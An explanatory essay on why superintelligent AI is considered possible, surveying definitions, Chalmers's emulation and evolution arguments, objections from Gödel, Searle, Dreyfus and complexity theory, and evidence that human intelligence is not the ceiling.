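# Why smarter-than-human artificial intelligence is considered possible: the case from computing and intelligence amplification

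## What does "smarter than human" mean, and what exactly is claimed?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Most people who use the word have in mind a computer system that would outdo, for example, the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiation. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the best known route to superintelligence, and the two usual alternatives are whole brain emulation and intelligence amplification (IA). Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer, reproducing its internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Intelligence amplification would raise people's own intellectual ability through biology, implants, tools or organisation, without building a separate machine mind.

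### Where the idea comes from

The question is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing dismissed "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and proposed a test instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to tell which is which. A machine only needs to match a person to pass, but in 1951 Turing predicted that machine thinking, once started, would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

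In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, widened the field. Speaking at a symposium under NASA sponsorship, he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

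- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- Interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that it would be reasonable to call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science could improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean work on networks and interfaces, which he thought was probably the easier route; the definition above also includes biology. He saw the existence of several means as "another reason for having confidence" in the outcome. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he counts five paths because he lists whole brain emulation separately from AI.

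The inference is sound only to the extent that the routes can fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four routes had a 30 per cent chance of working. The probability that at least one works would be about 76 per cent if the chances were independent, but only 30 per cent if all four depended on one shared condition. Vinge's list falls somewhere in between, because he says the first three routes all depend on better computer hardware. A stall in hardware would hold back those three and leave only the biological route unaffected.

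### What counts as intelligence

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, though their definitions overlap a good deal. Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed many of them in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and identified the recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, involves success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change. They summarized these features as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A pocket calculator does long division better than any person, but it has almost no intelligence in this sense because its range is so narrow. The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because, in their view, an agent would need both to succeed so widely.

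Some definitions of intelligence also require efficiency, so that an intelligent agent is one that makes the best use of limited time and resources. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) rejects that addition as either superfluous or wrong. Claims about superintelligence concern what a system achieves, however much power and space it uses. A machine that filled a warehouse and used as much electricity as a town might solve every problem better than any person, but it could still rank below a person under a strict efficiency test.

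They also concern performance and leave inner experience aside. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, says that a superintelligence might or might not be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulates that intelligence is to be measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. This sets aside an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a machine could match everything a person says and does and still lack a mind. Even if such a machine is possible, Chalmers thinks the narrower claim is still worth arguing about, because a machine that produced superhuman science without understanding it would change the world just as much.

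Intelligence may not be a single thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor called *g*. Others deny that any single quantity deserves to be called intelligence, and Chalmers grants that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. The definition of superintelligence partly avoids this problem, because if a system beats the best people in virtually every domain, we can say it is ahead without a common scale. But the word "greatly" still requires a way to measure the gap within each domain, and nobody has a good one for wisdom or social skill.

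### How far above human

"Smarter than human" can describe very different levels of intelligence. Human-level AI is a machine that performs the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as a capable person. Chalmers defines two levels above that. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Evidence that machines can reach one level is not necessarily evidence that they can reach the next.

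Bostrom's 1998 definition requires superiority in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He concluded that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. Although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

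### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms a superintelligence could take. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. Quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, which Bostrom illustrates with the difference between humans and other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, makes a rough comparison to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

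The collective form is consistent with Bostrom's earlier refusal to count companies, because the difference is one of degree. As Leo and Pablo state the definition in *Collective superintelligence*, the group's performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing firm or research community comes near that.

Adding more people is not equivalent to making one person faster, either. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who thought and typed ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Groups lose time communicating, and some work can't be divided. A group's one clear advantage is that its members know different things and approach problems differently, but a single fast system could in principle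 be given the same variety.

Vinge had made a similar distinction two decades before. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a human-like mind running at high speed. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about eleven and a half days for every second of theirs, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what, but he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

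Speed multiplies only what a mind can already do. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would exceed people in the way that people exceed dogs. Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who follows written rules with an unlimited supply of paper. Such a clerk could work through any computer program by hand, including the program of a superintelligent machine, which no dog could do. In a limited sense, then, no computable problem is beyond human reach. But the clerk might need longer than the age of the universe and would not have to understand any of the result. Bostrom's account of quality therefore depends on the phrase "in practice".

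Writers also disagree over whether speed should count. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so in his usage a human mind running a thousand times faster is no more intelligent. Bostrom counts such a mind as a superintelligence. Faster chips are thus fairly direct evidence for weak superhumanity and rather indirect evidence for strong superhumanity. Bostrom responds that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, since a fast enough mind would invent a better one.

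### Four senses of "possible"

People who argue about whether superintelligence is possible often mean different things by "possible." The weakest claim is that the idea contains no contradiction, unlike "a number larger than every number." A mind that outperforms every human at nearly everything seems to meet this standard, unless intelligence can't be compared between different systems or human intelligence is somehow the highest possible by its nature. Questions of definition matter for this claim but for little else.

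A stronger claim is that the laws of physics allow smarter-than-human AI. The evidence for this concerns what brains are and how much computing matter and energy can support. Human beings are proof that physics permits human-level intelligence, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human processing comes close to the physical limit. The claim does not depend on available technology. Turing specified that he was asking about "imaginable computers" rather than the ones in working order in 1950.

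Physics may permit a superintelligence without people being able to build one, just as it permits a second moon that nobody can build. Construction also depends on software, scanning equipment, genetics and money. The human example is less helpful on this question. Evolution produced human intelligence, which shows that such intelligence can arise, but as the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* concedes, it is unclear how much this reveals about the effort required. An opponent can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

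The fourth claim is that people will probably build smarter-than-human AI soon. Trends in computing power, surveys of experts and guesses about investment bear on this claim, as do wars, bans and loss of interest. Bostrom warned in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility cannot show when something will happen, even if there is demand for it. Vinge and others did attach dates to their predictions. A missed date is evidence against the forecaster's method but barely affects the other three claims. However, if the idea were contradictory or a law of physics ruled it out, every forecast that it will be built would be wrong.

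### Brains and computers in a few terms

The human brain contains something like a hundred billion neurons, or nerve cells. Neurons influence one another through junctions called synapses; Bostrom used a round figure of 5,000 synapses per neuron. When the signals arriving at a neuron push it past a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its fibre to the synapses at the far end. Brains learn in large part by changing the strength of their synapses.

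Computer engineers usually measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on two numbers, such as a multiplication. To compare a brain with a computer, one has to convert spikes and synapses into FLOP/s, and the result depends on how much of the biological detail matters to thought.

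### The argument in five steps

The case for the possibility of superintelligence, in the sense of something that people could bring about, runs as follows.

1. Brains are physical systems, and human intelligence is what they do.
2. A machine can do what a brain does when it thinks.
3. The human level is not the highest level of intelligence that there can be.
4. Computing hardware is powerful enough for the job, or can become so.
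5. People can follow at least one route from present technology to an intellect well beyond the human level.

Chalmers gives a shorter version, forecasting AI that at least equals humans, then AI that exceeds them, then AI that vastly exceeds them. He sets out his premises so that an opponent must say which one is false and accept what follows from denying it. The longer list can be used the same way. Steps 1 and 2 imply that a machine with human ability is physically possible, and step 3 implies that greater ability is possible too. The last two steps imply that engineers could build such machines, though none of the five gives a date.

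Step 4 proves little by itself, because a laboratory could own a computer as powerful as a thousand brains and not know what software to run on it. Bostrom noted in 1998 that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware, and Chalmers judged in 2010 that software was the bigger obstacle.

Not every route needs every step. Someone who rejects step 2, and holds that thought requires living tissue, must rule out AI and whole brain emulation. Drugs or genetic changes that improve a living brain would remain possible, because the improved brain is still living tissue, and step 4 hardly matters for them. Step 3 is harder to do without, but how strong it must be depends on the form of superintelligence. Even if no mind could be better in quality than the best human minds, a machine copy of one running a million times faster would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

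## Can a machine in principle do what a brain does?

The first two steps of the argument are that brains are physical systems and that a machine can do what brains do when they think. Chalmers gives two arguments for this, one based on copying the brain and the other on how brains came about.

### The emulation argument

The first argument relies on whole brain emulation, and Chalmers asks only that the copy reproduce a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. He reasons as follows:

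1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means AI at or above human level. "Before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Someone asking only what is possible in principle can leave out the timescale and the defeaters, and simply claim that another machine could emulate the brain.

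Chalmers counts any complex system as a machine if its parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and he sees no sign in biology that the brain is different. He thinks people could emulate the brain because a computer can simulate microphysical processes, the behaviour of a thing's smallest parts, to any degree of accuracy. The emulation would count as AI almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

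A practical project would simulate a brain's neurons and synapses rather than its individual atoms, and no one has yet done that for a whole human brain. An atom-by-atom simulation matters in principle because it would work even if neuroscientists never found a shortcut. But it requires that a computer can simulate all the physical processes in a brain, and writers often defend that claim with the wrong theorem.

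### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis, named after him and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that such a machine can carry out every effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that "effective" is a technical term here. It covers only what Turing's clerk could do by following exact instructions, without ingenuity. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea. Mathematicians trust it largely because several independent attempts to define calculation in the 1930s all arrived at exactly the same functions.

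None of this concerns brains, which might do something other than follow rules by rote. The philosopher Jack Copeland named the mistake of inferring that mental processes are computations from the Church–Turing thesis the "Church–Turing fallacy". It is an easy mistake to make. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a post on The Brains Blog, a philosopher describes opening a new encyclopedia and finding the fallacy, "to my astonishment", in an entry on AI that the philosopher had written.

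The emulation argument needs a claim about physics. A list of definitions from Hope College includes Thesis M, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can calculate from finite data with a finite program. This doesn't cover physical systems that follow no program. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram separately proposed a broader principle, that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Wolfram assumed that matter stores information at a finite density and transmits it at a finite rate. The principle is a conjecture, and a new discovery in physics could refute it.

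An approximate emulation of a brain would probably be enough. Brains are warm and noisy, and a person whose neurons fired a tiny fraction of a second earlier or later would still think much as before. However, the principle does not guarantee that an emulation would run fast enough to be useful.

### The evolution argument

Chalmers's other argument does not depend on copying anything:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
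2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution works by variation and selection, without foresight, and it started with no intelligence. Human designers can look ahead and abandon a bad idea without waiting for natural selection to eliminate it. Birds, bats and insects provided similar evidence about flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, they proved that something heavier than air could fly, although they did not show engineers how to do it.

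An opponent may argue that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so the opponent has to deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence evolved, so people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved even if that happened on one planet in a trillion. Their existence is therefore weak evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. But engineers wouldn't need the same luck, because they can study the brains that evolution has already made.

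The evolution argument doesn't specify a method, so the objection that the brain is too intricate to copy does not answer it. Chalmers mentions artificial evolution and machine learning, in which a system improves through exposure to data or an environment, and he doubts that programmers will ever write a mind directly. He admitted in 2010 that every method had disappointed its pioneers, and quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God." He took this history as a reason for caution, but still thought, on balance, that AI would eventually be possible.

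Both arguments fail if something nonphysical does part of the brain's work and no machine can reproduce its contribution. This would require a strong form of dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, in which a nonphysical mind affects neurons. Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this form of it. Even if consciousness affects behaviour, he sees little reason to think a machine could not emulate its role. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

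### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no single set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. His result applies to any system of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that is consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction. For any such system, Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic, usually written G, that is true exactly if the system has no proof of it. A proof of G would lead to a contradiction, so a consistent system cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

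The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates people from machines. A computer that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system, and it cannot prove that system's G. A human mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the mathematician is not that computer and, since the same argument applies to any other computer, is not a computer at all. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that the extra ability comes from the collapse of quantum states in the brain, which does something no algorithm can do.

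Critics dispute the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. But this system is supposed to capture everything the mathematician could ever prove, so it might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could check that it is consistent. Able logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege that the axioms Frege had published as a foundation for arithmetic led to a contradiction. A person could be a computer that cannot verify its own program, in which case Gödel's theorem would apply to that person too. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines.

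The theorem also applies to what a system can prove, and mathematicians do more than prove things. They guess, make mistakes and correct them. Programmers can write software that does this too, and its guesses may include statements it cannot prove.

Chalmers observes that even Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, and the case for superintelligence does not require the machine to be an ordinary computer. If neurons use some nonalgorithmic quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, similarly interprets Penrose as saying that human thought may be a computation in some sense, but of a kind that no Turing machine can perform.

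### Searle's Chinese room

Searle was willing to suppose that a computer could behave exactly like a person. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the shapes of the characters and passes back other characters, which the people outside take for a native speaker's answers. The man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

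Many critics reply that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics then say that the man's head would hold two sets of thoughts, and that he has access to only one. The dispute has lasted over forty years, partly because there is no agreed test for understanding apart from behaviour.

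In his 1981 argument, Block replaces the rulebook with a store of ready-made answers. His machine holds a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next line. Most people would deny that it is intelligent, however well it talks. Nobody could build it, since there are far more possible hour-long conversations than atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed to show that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent.

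Chalmers rejects Searle's conclusion and holds that a system which duplicates a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, will also have the brain's understanding and consciousness. Block's machine would not qualify, because its internal structure is nothing like a brain's. Whether Searle or Chalmers is right, the Chinese room cannot show that a machine will give worse answers than a person, because Searle assumes that the answers are just as good. Someone could argue separately that real machines will perform badly because they lack understanding, but that would require evidence of the failures.

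### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted failures in AI. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers represented knowledge as symbols and wrote explicit rules for manipulating them. Dreyfus thought this misdescribed human skill. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and often cannot state any rule. Applying a rule also takes judgment, and if that judgment consisted of more rules, applying those would take judgment too. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because having bodies and needs and growing up among other people gives them a sense of what matters in a situation. He thought no programmer could write that sense down as a list of facts.

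Dreyfus was largely right about programs based on explicit rules, which struggled with common sense for decades. But Chalmers points out that Dreyfus, too, allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works by "subsymbolic" processes. A neural network is roughly that sort of machine. It consists of many simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker as it learns from examples, and nobody writes its rules. If a mind also needs a body and a childhood, engineers can build robots or simulate bodies in virtual surroundings. Researchers would have to find out by experiment how much of a body or a childhood a machine needs.

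### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject neural networks as well. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they argue that a computer can run only what someone can express mathematically, and that no mathematics can adequately model the human mind. They treat the mind and brain together as a complex system in the physicist's sense, one that constantly takes in energy, has parts that change one another as they interact, and has no fixed boundary with its surroundings. They argue that the past behaviour of such a system gives no stable statistics for predicting its future behaviour. A neural network is a mathematical model fitted to samples of past behaviour, so they conclude that it cannot adequately model the mind either.

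One difficulty with Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that predicting a complex system differs from making another one like it. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but their models produce storms and cold fronts that behave much as real ones do. Similarly, an emulated person would not have to say exactly what the original would have said, only something the original might have said. People also deal with an unstable world on the basis of limited past experience, and Landgrebe and Smith need to explain what prevents a machine from doing the same. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether the missing ingredient was a property of carbon and, if so, whether a machine made of carbon would have it.

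Other writers have used complexity to argue for a limit on explanation. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that under certain conditions nobody could ever explain the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, extends the idea to neuroscientists' attempts to match brain measurements with behaviour. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy, goes further and argues against the view that the mind is a mechanism. It uses related results by Patricia Rich and colleagues, which imply that working out cognitive processes from behaviour is intractable even with perfect data. But a cipher machine is a mechanism even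 though an observer may have no practical way to recover its settings from its output. People also don't always need to explain something in order to make it. Parents produce intelligent beings without such an explanation, and developers train neural networks whose inner workings they understand only in part.

### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a mathematical version of the impossibility claim. They grant that human thought is a form of computation and that some algorithm would reproduce it, but they claim to prove that nobody can find such an algorithm in a feasible amount of time by learning from human behaviour.

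Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes the square of the size needs 10,000 steps. One that takes 2 to the power of the size needs about 10^30, which is far too many to be practical. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning to behave like a human is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that such problems are intractable, but no one has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

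The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She draws as many error-free samples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a human did in it. Her task is to find a program, no larger than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way. For each situation *s* there is a set *B_s* of behaviours a human might show, out of all possible behaviours *B*. Her program A succeeds if

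Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where *n* measures the complexity of the situations. If people might do 10 out of 1,000 possible things, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia has only to beat 1 per cent by a margin ε that does not shrink too quickly as situations grow more complex. She does not even have to succeed every time, provided that her chance of success does not shrink too quickly either.

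Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To prove that it is intractable, they connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples that each pair a string of *n* bits with one more bit, and is guaranteed that one of two cases holds. Either some small, efficient program predicts the last bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

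The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a tractable method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating the strings as situations and the final bits as behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, no good predictor exists.
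5. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in feasible time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M cannot exist.

The paper concludes from this that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". It also argues that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a tractable way of making and joining the pieces would be a tractable way of making the whole.

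### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that D changes meaning during the proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. If the method has to handle every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

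Guerzhoy objects that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to human beings, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them. Machines have classified them well since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. He compares the error to declaring one puzzle hard because its general class is hard.

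Human behaviour is not arbitrary. Chess players obey the rules of chess, speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences, and the photographs people respond to have the regular structure of natural scenes. Learning methods succeed by being biased towards the right kind of structure, as the networks that first did well on ImageNet were towards the structure of images. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that their result is a lower bound, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a very easy target. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder by requiring her to handle distributions that have nothing to do with people. A 2024 report on the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek gives a narrower version of the theorem, that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The proof does not justify the word "human" even in this version.

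One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling functions used in cryptography, whose outputs no one can learn to predict. But people run such algorithms with pen and paper or a computer, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps might have little trouble predicting the outputs. Leaving those steps out of the data would make the task unnatural. Predicting a message that someone has encrypted with a secret key is certainly impossible, but people can't do it either. Guerzhoy concludes that no one has proved machines can't learn all of human behaviour, though he doesn't claim that they can. He adds that a proof of impossibility would first need a precise mathematical description of what counts as human-like.

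The same journal, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, accepted his reply and lists it under 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer. Van Rooij and Guest have continued to warn psychologists about AI, most recently in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also applies the evolution argument to claims of intractability. If physical processes on Earth produced beings with human language, and producing such beings is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. He finds it easier to doubt the conjecture that P does not equal NP. The argument has less force against the 2024 theorem than against broader claims, because evolution never had to imitate an existing pattern of behaviour from samples. It does count against inferring from the theorem that human-level minds are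 too hard for any process to produce.

Problems that are hard in general can also be solvable in many practical cases. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. The 2024 theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is among the hard problems that can be solved in practice.

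### What the objections would block

Even if Searle and Block are right, a machine could outperform every human being, although it would have no mind, or at least its performance would not prove that it had one. The other objections concern performance, but most of them rule out only a particular kind of machine.

Dreyfus's argument counts against programs that follow explicit rules. If Lucas and Penrose are right, no ordinary computer can match everything a human mathematician can come to know. Such a computer might still surpass people in physics, medicine or negotiation, and even in most of mathematics, because Lucas and Penrose identify no practical task at which it must fail. Their objection would not apply to a device that used Penrose's quantum process.

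If someone repaired the intractability theorem, it would block only one way of building AI, learning human behaviour from examples. An emulation made from a brain scan relies on different data. The theorem also defines success as resemblance to people, although the paper uses the term "human-level" as well as "human-like". A chess program that learns by playing against itself does not imitate people, and a brilliant move that no human would consider counts as an error under the paper's definition. A proof that machines cannot behave like people would therefore not rule out machines that outperform them.

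Landgrebe and Smith's argument rules out more. If no computer can cope with complex systems, emulations fail along with AI, and a machine could surpass people only in closed domains such as chess. Strong dualism is broader still, since it could mean that no artificial device, whatever its physics, can do any task that depends on the nonphysical part of the mind.

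## Why would human intelligence not be the highest possible?

An exact copy of a brain would be only as intelligent as the original. The case for superintelligence therefore needs a third step, which is to show that intelligence can exceed the human level. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from the history of the brain and the differences between people.

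### The limits on an evolved brain

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring. Intelligence helps with that, but a bigger brain needs more food and takes longer to grow, and selection stops favouring it once these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* concludes that the human level is "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker" rather than a natural plateau.

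Energy is one constraint on the human brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while an Nvidia H100, a chip that developers use to train AI models, draws about 700, according to *Your brain runs on a light bulb*. Human ancestors had to get the brain's energy from food every day, even during a famine. Engineers can buy more electricity, and a building with a 20-megawatt supply has a million times the brain's power budget.

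Even if the brain uses its 20 watts very efficiently, a machine can do more work by using more energy. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, argues that if brains are already near the practical physical limits of energy efficiency, machines that match them will have little room left for rapid improvement. (One such limit is Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit.) But efficiency is the work done per unit of energy, and it doesn't limit how much energy a machine can use.

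Birth also limits the size of a baby's brain, because the head has to pass through the mother's pelvis and walking upright favours a compact pelvis. According to *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, human newborns have no more than 30 per cent of their adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65 per cent in the great apes. The rest grows after birth, while parents feed and protect a helpless child for years.

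Biologists disagree about how much the pelvis limits head size at birth. Some propose that pregnancy ends when the mother's body approaches the most energy it can spend, and *Take it to the limit* describes the question as unresolved. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured the fit between newborn heads and birth canals across a wide range of primates. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but squirrel monkeys and bushbabies have tighter ones. A tight fit therefore doesn't make larger heads impossible, though it can be dangerous. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16 per cent of infants were stillborn. Neither the pelvis nor the mother's energy restricts a computer.

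The human genome is also too short to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or a few gigabits of information (Hsu, 2014, *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*). By Bostrom's figures, a brain has some 500 trillion synapses, roughly 80,000 for every bit in the genome. Every child therefore has to learn most of what it knows from scratch.

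Removing these limits would not let brains grow indefinitely. Signals take over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's, and Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* argues that physics would constrain brains even if evolution solved the birth-canal problem. But these are limits on neurons, and signals travel much faster in a machine, so a machine could be far larger before delays became as serious.

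### The argument from recency

Bostrom added an argument from timing in his 2014 book. If intelligence rises slowly over millions of years, and a species starts a technological civilisation soon after it becomes intelligent enough, then the first species to do so will be only just intelligent enough. Humans went from the first farms to spacecraft in roughly 12,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have changed the brain much. Bostrom therefore thinks people are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to start such a civilisation, and sees no reason to place them near the maximum for a biological species.

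The timing does not fit perfectly, because *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and people with brains much like ours lived for a very long time without farming. Climate or the slow accumulation of knowledge may have delayed farming, and human intelligence may have stopped rising well before it began. But intelligence could have stopped rising far below any maximum because the disadvantages of larger brains outweighed the benefits. Humans could be at the top only if the least intelligence that can start a civilisation were almost the same as the greatest that can exist, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

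### The argument from variation

Two people's genomes differ at about one position in a thousand, about a tenth as much as human and chimpanzee genomes differ. These differences between people, along with upbringing and education, separate an average person from the mathematician John von Neumann. Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate who knew Einstein well, said he had never met a mind as quick as von Neumann's. Hsu, a physicist, argues that some possible human genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an average person.

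His reasoning is statistical. He estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each only slightly, and that the rarer version of each is usually the harmful one. In a simple model:

1. A person has a 10 per cent chance of carrying the harmful version at each of the 10,000 places, so the average person carries 1,000 of them.
2. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 30.
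3. Someone six standard deviations above average, which is Hsu's guess for von Neumann, still carries about 820.
4. Someone who carried none would be about 33 standard deviations above average.

Hsu's own rougher calculation ignores how rare the harmful versions are and gives about 100 standard deviations instead of 33. In the simple model, the chance of being born with no harmful versions is 0.9^10,000, or less than one in 10^457. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so nobody has come close to having none.

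Breeders have achieved shifts of this size in other species. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content, the maize strains with the most and least oil differ by about 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

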